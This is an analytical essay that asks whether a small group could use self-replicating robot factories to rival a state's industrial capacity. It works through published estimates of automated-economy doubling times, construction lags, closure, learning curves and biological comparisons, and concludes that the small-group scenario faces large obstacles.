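# Could a small group outbuild a state with self-replicating robot factories?

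## What is claimed, and what has to be checked

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can make all, or nearly all, of the machines in the set. No single robot has to copy itself. For example, a foundry casts the frame of a lathe, the lathe turns shafts for a robot arm, and the arm assembles another lathe, until eventually there are two of everything. Industry already works roughly this way, but it needs people at every stage, so the supply of workers limits how fast it can grow. Some researchers expect AI to remove that limit. If software could do the workers' thinking and robots their physical work, machines could build more machines without waiting for people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid, compounding growth in physical production that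 would follow.

In the strongest form of the claim, a small group (a company, a faction or a handful of people, with no major state openly behind it) gets capable AI and robots before governments put them to use. It starts with a modest stock of machines, has them copy themselves, and puts everything they make back into growth. Capacity doubles within a year, perhaps within months, and after some years the group controls as much industry as a state, along with whatever weapons that industry can make. It does all this without obtaining permits, raising outside capital or being detected.

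The question combines two claims, that an automated economy could double in a year or so and that a small group could use such growth to outbuild a state. Only the first has serious published support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to conclude that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. The argument depends on AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and Binder does not predict when that will arrive. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objected that such an analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but is very little help in judging how likely it is. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to a small group, whose position differs from a whole economy's in almost every respect.

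The idea that a small group could do this alone has much less support. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is mainly about the United States and China, and considers a single company only in a closing "bonus". In that scenario, the company gains a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, and doubles it every month for nine months. It ends up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. The essay calls this plausible but unlikely, though a later addition raises the odds somewhat because the company's AI would by then have improved a great deal. Rivalling one state is easier than outgrowing the world, so a small group would need less capital than this. But the company operates openly. It spends a trillion dollars, lobbies hard and fights antitrust cases in court, and the scenario works only if the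 government does not intervene. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter went further and argued that even a small nation could do it, given a head start of years or possibly months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A small nation, though, has its own territory, laws and power grid. Both arguments therefore assume advantages that the builder would not have under the strongest claim.

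Either claim could also be wrong on its own. A small group could not catch up with a state this way if automated industry doubled only once a decade, and even if it doubled every year, the group might still lack the machines, the site or the time.

### The basic terms in one example

Replication starts from a seed, the initial stock of machines, materials and money. The doubling time is how long the stock of productive machinery takes to double, and it equals 0.693 divided by the continuous growth rate. If the seed's machines weigh 1,000 tonnes and the stock of machinery doubles every year, it reaches 1,024,000 tonnes after ten years, ignoring wear. At half that growth rate, the stock doubles every two years and reaches only 32,000 tonnes in the same period, 1/32 as much.

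Construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capacity and that capacity producing anything. Suppose the seed still makes new machinery at the pace that gave the one-year doubling, but each new unit needs a further year of building work before it runs. The units that start running this year were then made by last year's smaller stock, so the steady growth rate g satisfies g = 0.693 × e^(−g). This gives a g of about 0.44, or a doubling time of roughly 19 months. At that rate, the stock grows about 85-fold in ten years.

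Closure is the share of a factory's own parts and materials, usually by mass, that it can make for itself. The rest has to be bought, and the amount grows as fast as the factory does. At 90% closure, the first copy of a 1,000-tonne seed factory needs 100 tonnes from outside. The tenth doubling needs 51,200 tonnes, and all ten together need 102,300, about a hundred times the weight of the original machines. A small group might buy the first 100 tonnes without attracting attention, but the 51,200 tonnes for the tenth doubling would be much harder to hide.

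### From von Neumann to the present

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first scientist to work seriously on machines that copy themselves, in the years after the Second World War. As Freitas and Gilbreath recount in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), his "kinematic" model is a machine in a sea of spare parts with a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either adds it to the copy or throws it back. When the copy is complete, the parent copies its tape into the offspring and switches it on. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), a review, distinguishes the model from something like crystal growth because the factory must contain a "universal constructor", a machine that can read instructions and build any machine in the factory, including itself. Von Neumann described five models. According to *Self-Replication and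 Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, he worked out the constructor in detail only for the most abstract one, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules.

Von Neumann's kinematic machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts. He recognized that replication becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. A factory where robots assemble delivered motors, gearboxes and chips falls somewhere between that example and real replication, so for any such factory we should check what is delivered from outside.

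That volume came out of a 1980 NASA summer study, which proposed landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon and growing it, using only local materials, into a factory able to copy itself. Freitas (1981) then examined how close the design could come to closure in materials. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, set out the mathematics of several kinds of exponential growth and sketched a 20-year development programme. No lunar factory was built. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, described working laboratory-scale replicators, some of them made of LEGO. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still described factories where robots build robots as science fiction. That was too strong, since robots already work in robot factories, though with parts that others supply.

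The NASA team tried to design a replicating factory from scratch, whereas recent writers start from existing industry. Binder asks how fast that industry would grow if machines did the workers' jobs as well. The calculation uses another of von Neumann's results, the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The closure problem doesn't arise for the world as a whole, because its industry already makes its own machines, but it remains for a small group, which owns almost none of that industry. The subject is also still little studied. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, estimates that it gets about 1% of the attention given to AI improving itself.

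### Three stages, and why they come late

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, while allowing that people might choose to stop before the end. It begins with AI-directed human labour. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do, advises each of them in real time, reorganises whole plants and coordinates large projects. The estimated gain in physical output is about tenfold, from three factors:

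| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | Office workers change jobs once AI does their old ones |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar give as roughly 10. This estimate is generous. Top firms owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice cannot quickly supply, and the estimate accounts for that only by using a less extreme benchmark. Top firms probably also employ better workers, whom the estimate has already counted. Doubling the number of labourers also requires roughly twice as many tools. The gain happens only once, because a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, after which people are working about as well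 as they can. A small group would gain even less, because it would have to hire office workers one at a time and could not rely on a whole nation's office workers changing jobs. That leaves at most a sixfold gain from the workforce it already has, and a large workforce wearing cameras would make secrecy difficult.

Fully autonomous robot factories come next. Davidson and Hadshar expect the change to be gradual, with people keeping the tasks they do comparatively best until robots do everything, including making robots. Many of the robots would look human at first, because most equipment is built for human bodies. Only at this stage could machinery multiply without a matching supply of workers. They tentatively estimate that the first doubling times would be around a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. The reasoning is that small objects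 take less time to make.

All of this starts later than AI's own improvement and runs more slowly. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks and subject to real-world frictions, and records of how people do them are scarce and expensive to collect. Robot technology also improves more slowly, with a doubling time that Davidson and Hadshar put at perhaps one to four years, compared with a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms. A developer who has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar ordering for AI's inputs, with about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new chip design into production, and years to build a new chip factory. *Preparing for the Intelligence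 Explosion* (2025) also predicts a fairly gradual start, since people will have to help build the first capable robots.

This delay is a problem for a small group because its one advantage is a lead in AI, which it has to turn into factories before rivals catch up. A six-month lead in software may be worth little if the first autonomous factory takes two years to build.

### Making everything, or buying and selling

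A closed group makes everything itself, so it needs a complete industry: ore, refined metals, chemicals, bearings, motors, chips, power equipment, and the machines that make each of these. Binder's tables divide the US economy into 402 industries. A closed group could do without restaurants and insurers, but it would have to reproduce much of the rest on a small scale. Forethought considers this objection for countries and concedes that none is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Forethought replies that a dominant country could withstand the loss, even if output fell to a third of its former level for a while. A small group has no large output to fall back on.

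A trading group skips most of that work. It buys what it cannot make and sells something to pay for it, so it needs willing suppliers, money, and the legal standing to sign contracts, own land and import goods. The novelist Samuel Butler gave a good analogy in *Erewhon* in 1872, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. A trading group's factory also reproduces with outside help, and can do so only while its suppliers keep selling to it.

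Trade can speed up growth in the early years, since revenue buys ready-made machines, but capacity used to make goods for sale can't be used to build more factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes automated factories that could double in two years but devote only three quarters of their capacity to new factories. The stock then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and takes about two and a half years to double. Binder expects investors in a robot boom to outbid one another for machinery, which would raise prices just when the group most needs to buy. Sellers would also have a record of every purchase.

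A group could begin by trading and make more for itself as it grew, but it cannot have a trading group's quick start and a closed group's independence at the same time. Loose versions of the claim tend to assume both.

### The questions to answer

Someone judging the claim has to settle, in this order:

1. How fast could machinery double with today's production methods, if labour were no constraint?
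2. Could better technology and AI management bring that down to months?
3. How small can a factory be and still copy itself, and what would such a seed cost?
4. How much of itself can a robot factory make, and who supplies the rest?
5. How much time do new mines and refineries add?
6. How much do permits, zoning and grid connections add?
7. Could the group power its factories without the grid?
8. Which governments would host the build-up, and on what terms?
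9. How many doublings lie between a private start and a state's capacity?
10. Could an ordinary robot or drone business hide growth on that scale?
11. What is left of the group's lead once states automate too?
12. Could molecular manufacturing, which would build products by positioning molecules under programmed control, get round these obstacles?

The chain is only as fast as its slowest necessary step. Some steps can be skipped for a while; for example, a group that can buy scrap metal does not need a mine until the scrap runs short. A one-time delay, such as the search for a host country, only postpones the start, but a shortage that returns with each copy sets the doubling time. If the machines could double every year but their power supply only every three years, the factory would double every three years once it had used up the spare power. It would then grow about tenfold in a decade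 instead of 1,024-fold.

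## Estimating the doubling time with today's production methods

Simple calculations for self-replicating industry give doubling times from six weeks to more than two years, even when they assume the same machines and the same supply of AI workers. Most of the spread comes from differences in how much of industry has to double. The estimates below assume that robots and AI take over people's jobs but factories otherwise work as they do now.

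### What a robot earns

The quickest estimate compares a robot's price with the wages it saves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical study behind the claim that output could double yearly, Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year, replacing people paid $30 an hour. It does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it earns back its price in six weeks. The $30,000 is a guess at what a robot would cost if mass-produced. According to Binder, humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Tesla hopes to sell its Optimus for less than $20,000.

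Binder rightly does not treat the six weeks as a doubling time, which would mean one robot becoming more than 400 within a year. A welder is worth $30 an hour in a plant that already has steel, electricity and a crane, and a second welder needs a second set of all three. The robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it and for the mines and power stations that supply that factory, because these already exist and their owners can spread the cost over decades. If the number of robots doubles every few weeks, the plants, factories, mines and power stations have to double every few weeks too.

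Suppose, for illustration, that each $30,000 robot needs $400,000 of machine tools, buildings, mines and power plant behind it. The full set then costs $430,000, and a robot that earns $260,000 a year would take about 20 months to pay for another set. Halving the robot's own price would shorten this by three weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar calculate the payback time with more cautious figures and then correct it. Their robot costs $100,000 and does six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year (a factor of three for working day and night, and a factor of two for good direction by AI), so it pays for itself in five months. Their main correction is for the factories. If a builder normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, a robot population that doubles every year has to recover that cost in one, so that part of the robot's price rises tenfold. Factories that now take a year or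 two to build would also have to go up in weeks, which would be enormously expensive if it were possible at all. With a two-year doubling time, a robot's earnings roughly cover its price, because factory costs rise only fivefold and the robot has 24 months to earn the money instead of five. This gives a doubling time of one to two years. They then halve it to about a year, assuming that half of a robot's price now pays for human engineers and managers whom AI would replace. They rightly give this method less weight than the next one, since so much of the answer comes from the corrections.

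Any estimate can be tested for the payback error by cutting the assumed price of a robot tenfold. If the doubling time also falls tenfold, the estimate includes the robots but leaves out the industry that supplies them.

### What a factory earns

A better sum starts from the whole stock of equipment. Value added is what a firm's output is worth after it has paid for the materials and services it bought. In 2022 American manufacturers owned $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value. If they had put all of that into copies of their own plant, they would have needed 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to build as much again. (Davidson and Hadshar, who use these figures, print them as billions by mistake.)

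Two refinements roughly cancel out. New plant starts producing before the 2.1 years are up, so growth compounds at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and the doubling time is 0.693/0.48, or 1.4 years. But machines wear out, and if manufacturers have to replace a tenth of the stock each year, growth falls to 0.38 a year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

The ratio ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital, but Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run through the night to more than make up for the cost of robots. Construction time adds a little to the doubling time. Their estimate falls from two years to one because they assume management by superhumanly capable AI, which they think might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. An estimate for today's methods should exclude this assumption, since it is a judgement about how much better people or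 machines could run a factory. Without it, this approach gives about two years.

Even two years may be too short, because the $5.4 trillion covers only manufacturing. It leaves out mines, power stations, railways and builders' equipment, all of which would have to double as well. Davidson and Hadshar's historical comparisons have the same gap. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but none of those industries had to double the world's steel mills to do so. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling times at around a year in their main text and at a few years in their appendix.

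### What every industry needs from every other

Input-output tables cover the whole economy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945, as Binder recounts, he used it to project America's 1950 steel requirements to within a couple of percentage points. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. One entry, for example, gives the value of the steel used to make a dollar's worth of cars. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 industries and added the public roads, water systems and electric utilities private firms depend on, which brought the total capital stock to $34 trillion.

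Whatever an industry makes in a year has to go somewhere. If nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, the balance for all the industries together is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of yearly outputs. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must have installed. When every industry grows at the rate g, gBx is the new equipment they need each year. Only one growth rate solves the equation with every output positive, and it comes with one particular mix of industries. Mathematicians call the rate an eigenvalue and the mix an eigenvector. The rate is von Neumann's maximum growth rate.

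Two industries are enough to do this by hand. One makes machines, and the other makes materials and power.

| | Machines | Materials and power |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up per $1 of output | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Installed machines needed per $1 of yearly output | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Share of installed machines that wears out each year | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the machine makers produce $100 million of machines a year. They use $40 million of materials, and the materials industry uses another $10 million itself, so it must produce $50 million. The machine makers need $50 million of installed machines and the materials industry needs $100 million, for a total of $150 million. Of the year's new machines, $15 million replace worn-out ones and $85 million add to the stock. The growth rate g is therefore 85/150, or 0.57 a year, and the stock doubles in about 15 months. Counting only the machine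 makers would give $100 million of output from $50 million of equipment, less $5 million for wear, and a doubling time of four and a half months.

People still do all the work in this example, so Binder adds two industries to replace them. One builds robots, which every other industry buys as equipment. The other runs data centres and sells computing for the AI that controls the robots. A $30,000 robot replaces about four workers on $70,000 a year, so replacing each dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. A server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, and can replace the thinking of about 130 workers, which adds another 5 cents per dollar of wages. If wages were 30% of output in the two-industry example, or $45 million, the robots and servers would add less than $7 million to the $150 million of equipment, and the doubling time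 would rise by less than a month. If the robots and servers cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise to 23 months.

The server figure is the least certain of these. It assumes that a quadrillion calculations a second match a human brain, an estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder therefore reran the full model with robots and computing at ten times the cost. With plants running at wartime intensity, growth fell from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rose from about 11 months to 18. The effect is modest because robot making is only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy and data centres are 0.5%. Construction is 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% in the United States today, and machinery is 17.1%, compared with 1.1%.

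The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours machines run. Binder's "emergency" rate assumes that plants run around the clock, as in a war, except when they stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The theoretical limit is 168 hours a week, with no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it and shows the resulting annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets.

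| Assumption added | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| New plant takes time to open | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

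The growth rate of 0.59 a year is the most useful single estimate, but it is more likely to be too high than too low for an economy that uses today's methods. The allowance for ores and fuels may be too small. With it, growth is 0.70 a year at emergency running, before any lags, whereas Binder's separate runs for an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants, or by solar panels with batteries, give 0.45 to 0.50. If plants kept their current hours, the rate with lags would be 0.45, a doubling time of a year and a half. Ten doublings take just over seven years at 0.95, nearly 12 at 0.59 and about 22 at 0.32.

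The last row matters more for a country than for a small group, which has few people to feed. But spending on wages, taxes or anything else besides new capacity slows the group's growth in the same way. Binder also wrote that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That implies a maximum rate of about 0.83 per year, so it seems to leave out lags and depletion. With a maximum rate of 0.59, reinvesting half gives a doubling time of 28 months.

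Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the statistics are unreliable for this purpose, doubling times ranged from 1 year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, with 1.3 years for the United States. Binder also cites earlier work that assumes full automation and reaches similar results, including *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is not fully independent of Binder's, because they credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the comparison of capital with value added.

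### Waiting for new plant to open

In the earlier example, a one-year lag stretched the doubling time from 12 months to 19. The same reasoning works for a lag of any length. Let K(t) be the machinery running at time t, and suppose it makes new machinery at the rate kK(t), ignoring wear. If each new unit takes L years to start work, then

dK/dt = kK(t − L)

With steady growth, K(t) is proportional to e^(gt), and substituting this gives

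g = k·e^(−gL)

Because g is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and keep putting the result back in. With k = 1 and a half-year lag, a first guess of 1 gives 0.61, which gives 0.74, then 0.69, and the values settle at 0.70. The doubling time is 0.99 years, compared with 0.69 with no lag. A two-year lag gives g = 0.43 and a doubling time of 1.6 years. Adding two years to 0.69 would give 2.7, which is too long because the existing machines keep producing during the lag.

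Lags reduce the growth rate most when growth is fast. Machinery ten times as productive (k = 10) would double in 25 days with no lag, but in seven and a half months with a two-year lag. Anyone who predicts a doubling time of weeks therefore has to explain how buildings, power supplies and heavy equipment could all be in service within weeks.

Binder applies the same reasoning to each type of good and assumes a lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month lag is a little less optimistic than it sounds, because builders commit materials throughout a project. The average item waits about half the construction time, so a six-month lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the lag were two years for structures and still about one month for equipment, Binder's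 emergency rate before depletion would fall from 0.79 to 0.48.

### Starting from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries. The United States is far from that mix, since it makes plenty of consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the transition, in which a planner continuously directs investment across 71 industries while consumption stays at today's level. Binder found that electricity generation, probably the best single measure of industrial size, would double in about four years and again in another two.

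The first doubling is slow because the country makes too little machinery and metal. Machine-tool factories have to make more machine tools for themselves before they can equip power stations in quantity. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months from its low base. Electricity doubles last because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each extra unit of power. Extra saving does not help much, because once the economy invests about 70% of its income, machine makers cannot use more money any faster. Stripping existing houses, shops and hospitals for parts would save a few months at most, even if nearly everything is reusable.

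The four-year figure also assumes an ideal planner who knows the whole plan in advance. In the same model, an economy that saves 30% of its income and waits a year for new plants to open needs almost seven years. But industry may already have shifted somewhat towards robots and machine tools by the time AI can do all of this work, which would shorten the time needed.

A small group could avoid this delay. It has no shops or hospitals to convert and could buy the right mix of machinery from the start, so in principle it could grow at close to the maximum rate while the country around it was still rebalancing. This works only while its orders are small compared with the market for machine tools. Once its orders grow large, the group needs the same scarce equipment as everybody else, and sellers can raise their prices or turn it away.

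### Where the calculation could be wrong

Some readers of Binder's study expect leading-edge chips to limit how fast production can double, because the chip industry is extremely complex and its equipment takes years to order. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment involved, and that a sector with long lead times can compensate by starting more projects at once. Binder also admits to not having examined chips in detail, and this is a real gap. The model can be run with chips ten times as expensive, but it cannot represent a machine that only one company in the world can build, because it averages such machines in with the rest of their industry. The gap is less serious for a group's early years, because a rich company could buy the servers it needed before it began. By the model's figures, the thinking of 13,000 workers needs about 100 servers, or some $43 million of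 equipment. Ten doublings later, the company would need about 100,000 servers.

Tasks that resist automation are a more general problem. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. But better machines do little for an economy in which other necessary work remains manual. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth from then until 2023 would not have happened, even with all the improvements in the machines themselves.

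Binder's reply also relies on a national workforce, and a small group has no freed workers to call on. If the group's seed factory does the work of 2,000 people and 5% of that work still needs a human, the group must employ 100 people. After ten doublings it would employ more than 100,000 and would no longer be a small group.

Economists have a longer list of objections to very fast growth in general. Davidson assessed many of them in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which defined explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% a year, enough to double in 2.6 years. Binder's rate of 0.59 corresponds to 80% a year. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. In the one comprehensive expert survey he found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year, although they had not been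 asked to consider advanced AI.

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), argued that forecasts of this kind depend on a knife-edge assumption. The growth models behind them make output proportional to capital raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, capital can keep growing at the same rate forever. If it is even slightly below 1, each addition yields less than the last and growth eventually fades. This is correct, but the fading can take a long time. With a power of 0.9, output per unit of capital halves after ten doublings, so a doubling time of one year would become two. That is a serious delay, though a group could still have grown a thousandfold by then. There is also less reason to expect falling returns in Binder's model, because each new machine comes with its own robots, power and materials in the same proportions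 as before. Returns fall only where something cannot be copied, such as good ore or land.

Hammond also cites evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find, with research productivity halving every 13 years. This does not affect Binder's result, which assumes no new ideas. Hammond's better argument is that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the industrial equivalent of China's ghost cities. That is a problem for a company that has to sell its products, but a group that wants the machines for their own sake, or for weapons, needs customers only to pay for what it buys from outside.

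Finally, Hammond finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting, partly because present laws and property rights could not accommodate it. Input-output tables don't address this institutional objection, because they record how much steel a factory needs but not how long a town takes to approve the factory.

Grilo's objection about likelihood therefore stands, and Binder partly concedes it in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. The model assumes that machines can take over mining, building and toolmaking as well as office work, that their owners reinvest what they earn, and that governments let them. How likely the growth is depends on whether these assumptions hold. The model is more useful for ruling claims out, because its maximum growth rate applies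 to any group that uses the same methods, however well it plans. A group would need a growth rate of 8.3 a year to double its machinery every month with today's equipment. That is six times the 1.38 that Binder calculates for an economy with free labour and machines that never stop.

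## Testing the case for doubling in months

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated a doubling time of one year, and arguments for faster doubling change something that estimate held fixed. Binder later let production methods change and found that an automated economy could double every four to eight months, using only methods that industry uses now or used in the past. Other arguments go further and rely on costs that fall with experience, or on how fast animals breed.

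### Factories designed for machines

Binder's recalculation starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year. This is a little above the earlier 0.59, mainly because the recalculation leaves out the rising cost of ores and fuels.

The best-supported gain comes from removing what industry buys for its workers, such as meals, payroll software and head offices. Binder went through the tables row by row, cutting office buildings entirely and reducing vehicles and process buildings by a tenth because they no longer need cabs, bathrooms or locker rooms. This adds 0.20 to the growth rate and shortens the doubling time to nine and a half months. Binder is more confident of this change than of any other, and it is hard to see why a robot factory would need offices.

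Better management would add less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could supply, such as good management and research, and assumes that half of the resulting gain only saves labour, which is already cheap. That leaves a saving of about 6% on all manufacturing inputs. In the two-industry example from the last section, a 6% saving on all materials and machines would cut the doubling time from 15 months to 13.

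A fast-growing economy should also build things that wear out sooner. Suppose a building costs $1,000 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $700 and lasts ten. If the owner could earn 5% a year by investing the money elsewhere, the sturdy building costs $83 a year ($50 in lost earnings and $33 in wear) and the flimsy one $105. At 70% a year, the sturdy building costs $733 a year and the flimsy one $560. The principle is sound, but nobody knows how far it extends. Binder's more generous figures rely on limits that the AI model Claude estimated for each type of equipment without measurements. Those figures alone would add a little under 0.17 to the growth rate, about half of it from buildings.

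Finally, factories could use more labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of a present-day wage, so it would often be cheaper to use more robots with simpler tools. Economists have estimated how readily firms substitute labour for machinery, but they based their estimates on small changes in wages, and Binder applies them to a 92% fall. He warns against taking the results too seriously. Together with better management and shorter-lived equipment, using more labour adds between 0.40 and 0.53.

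Binder also tested labour-heavy production using historical records. American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the maximum growth rate they imply if labour is free has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with expensive equipment. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery used labour inefficiently, but it would suit an economy where labour costs almost nothing. Binder had a computer choose the cheapest method for each product from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the years. The computer tended to choose the oldest methods for heavy industrial goods and the 1987 methods for most machinery.

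| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Offices and services for workers removed | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Offices removed, older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

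The 1.12 figure is more credible than those above it because it compares tonnes of metal and kilowatt-hours of electricity rather than inflation-adjusted dollars. But the records are sparse, and for 1947 Binder had to assume that industries owned the same mix of equipment as in 1963. Older plants were also probably cheaper in part because they had less safety and pollution-control equipment.

None of these rates accounts for worse ores or more expensive fuel. In Binder's original model, accounting for these cut the growth rate by about a tenth once lags were included. The same reduction would lower 0.88 to 0.79, a doubling time of ten and a half months. In August 2026, Binder still gave the headline doubling time as roughly a year, and added that new production methods would make growth considerably faster.

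A small group could use only some of these savings at the start. It could do without offices, buy simple machine tools and put more robots on them. But manufacturers build equipment to last, and they no longer sell old designs such as a 1947 steel mill. The group would first have to design and make any short-lived or old-style equipment itself. Its first few doublings would therefore take close to a year each, even if later ones went faster.

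### Getting cheaper with experience

In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant fraction each time total production to date doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
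| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. If robots and other machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost halves.

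Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before, so the first ten take 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 months. Together they take 52 months, compared with 120 at a constant rate. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the ten would take 70 months. If it doubled after every one, they would take 24 months and the last would take 17 hours, which is far too short for any construction that involves pouring concrete.

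The 52-month figure depends on everything getting cheaper at the same pace. Robots are such a small part of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy that a steep learning curve for them does little by itself to speed up growth. The curves for construction and machinery matter much more. If half the cost of new capacity followed the learning curve and the other half never fell, the ten doublings would take 86 months, and no later doubling could take less than six months. Davidson and Hadshar note that a slower learning curve for factories or infrastructure could hold back growth.

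A small group is also at a disadvantage because learning curves depend on everything an industry has ever made, and a small producer adds little to that total. In May 2025 Davidson and Hadshar put the number of humanoid robots ever built at under 100,000. Suppose the world has made 100,000 and the group starts with 1,000 of them. When the group doubles its stock to 2,000, the world total rises by only 1%. The group would have to double its stock almost seven times to double the world total. With the same learning curve as before, its ten doublings would take 104 months, so learning would save 16 months instead of 68.

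This calculation understates the savings if the group makes a new kind of machine, because a new design starts its own learning curve and early improvements come quickly. AI might also learn more from each unit than human engineers do. But a group that mostly copies ordinary lathes, motors and pumps is unlikely to save much, since manufacturers have already made millions of them.

### Flies and rats

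Davidson and Hadshar also consider how fast replication could eventually become. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they set bacteria aside because such simple organisms may be unable to build anything complicated. They chose animals with brains, which can at least respond to their surroundings in sophisticated ways. They therefore treat doubling times of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed.

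Rat populations can double in six weeks, which is good evidence against the idea that complex things must take years to copy. A rat has muscles, sensors, a control system and organs that process chemicals, and it grows from a single cell without outside assembly. Anyone who argues that physics forbids a six-week doubling time has to explain how rats achieve it.

But rats do not have to make their own food. Their population doubles in six weeks only if someone supplies grain, which already contains the fats, sugars and proteins they need. Von Neumann's kinematic machine similarly depends on its sea of spare parts. A self-replicating factory that starts from ore has to do the equivalent of growing the grain as well. It also has to melt steel and purify silicon, while rats work at body temperature. And rats produce only more rats, whereas a group trying to rival a state needs vehicles, power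 stations and weapons.

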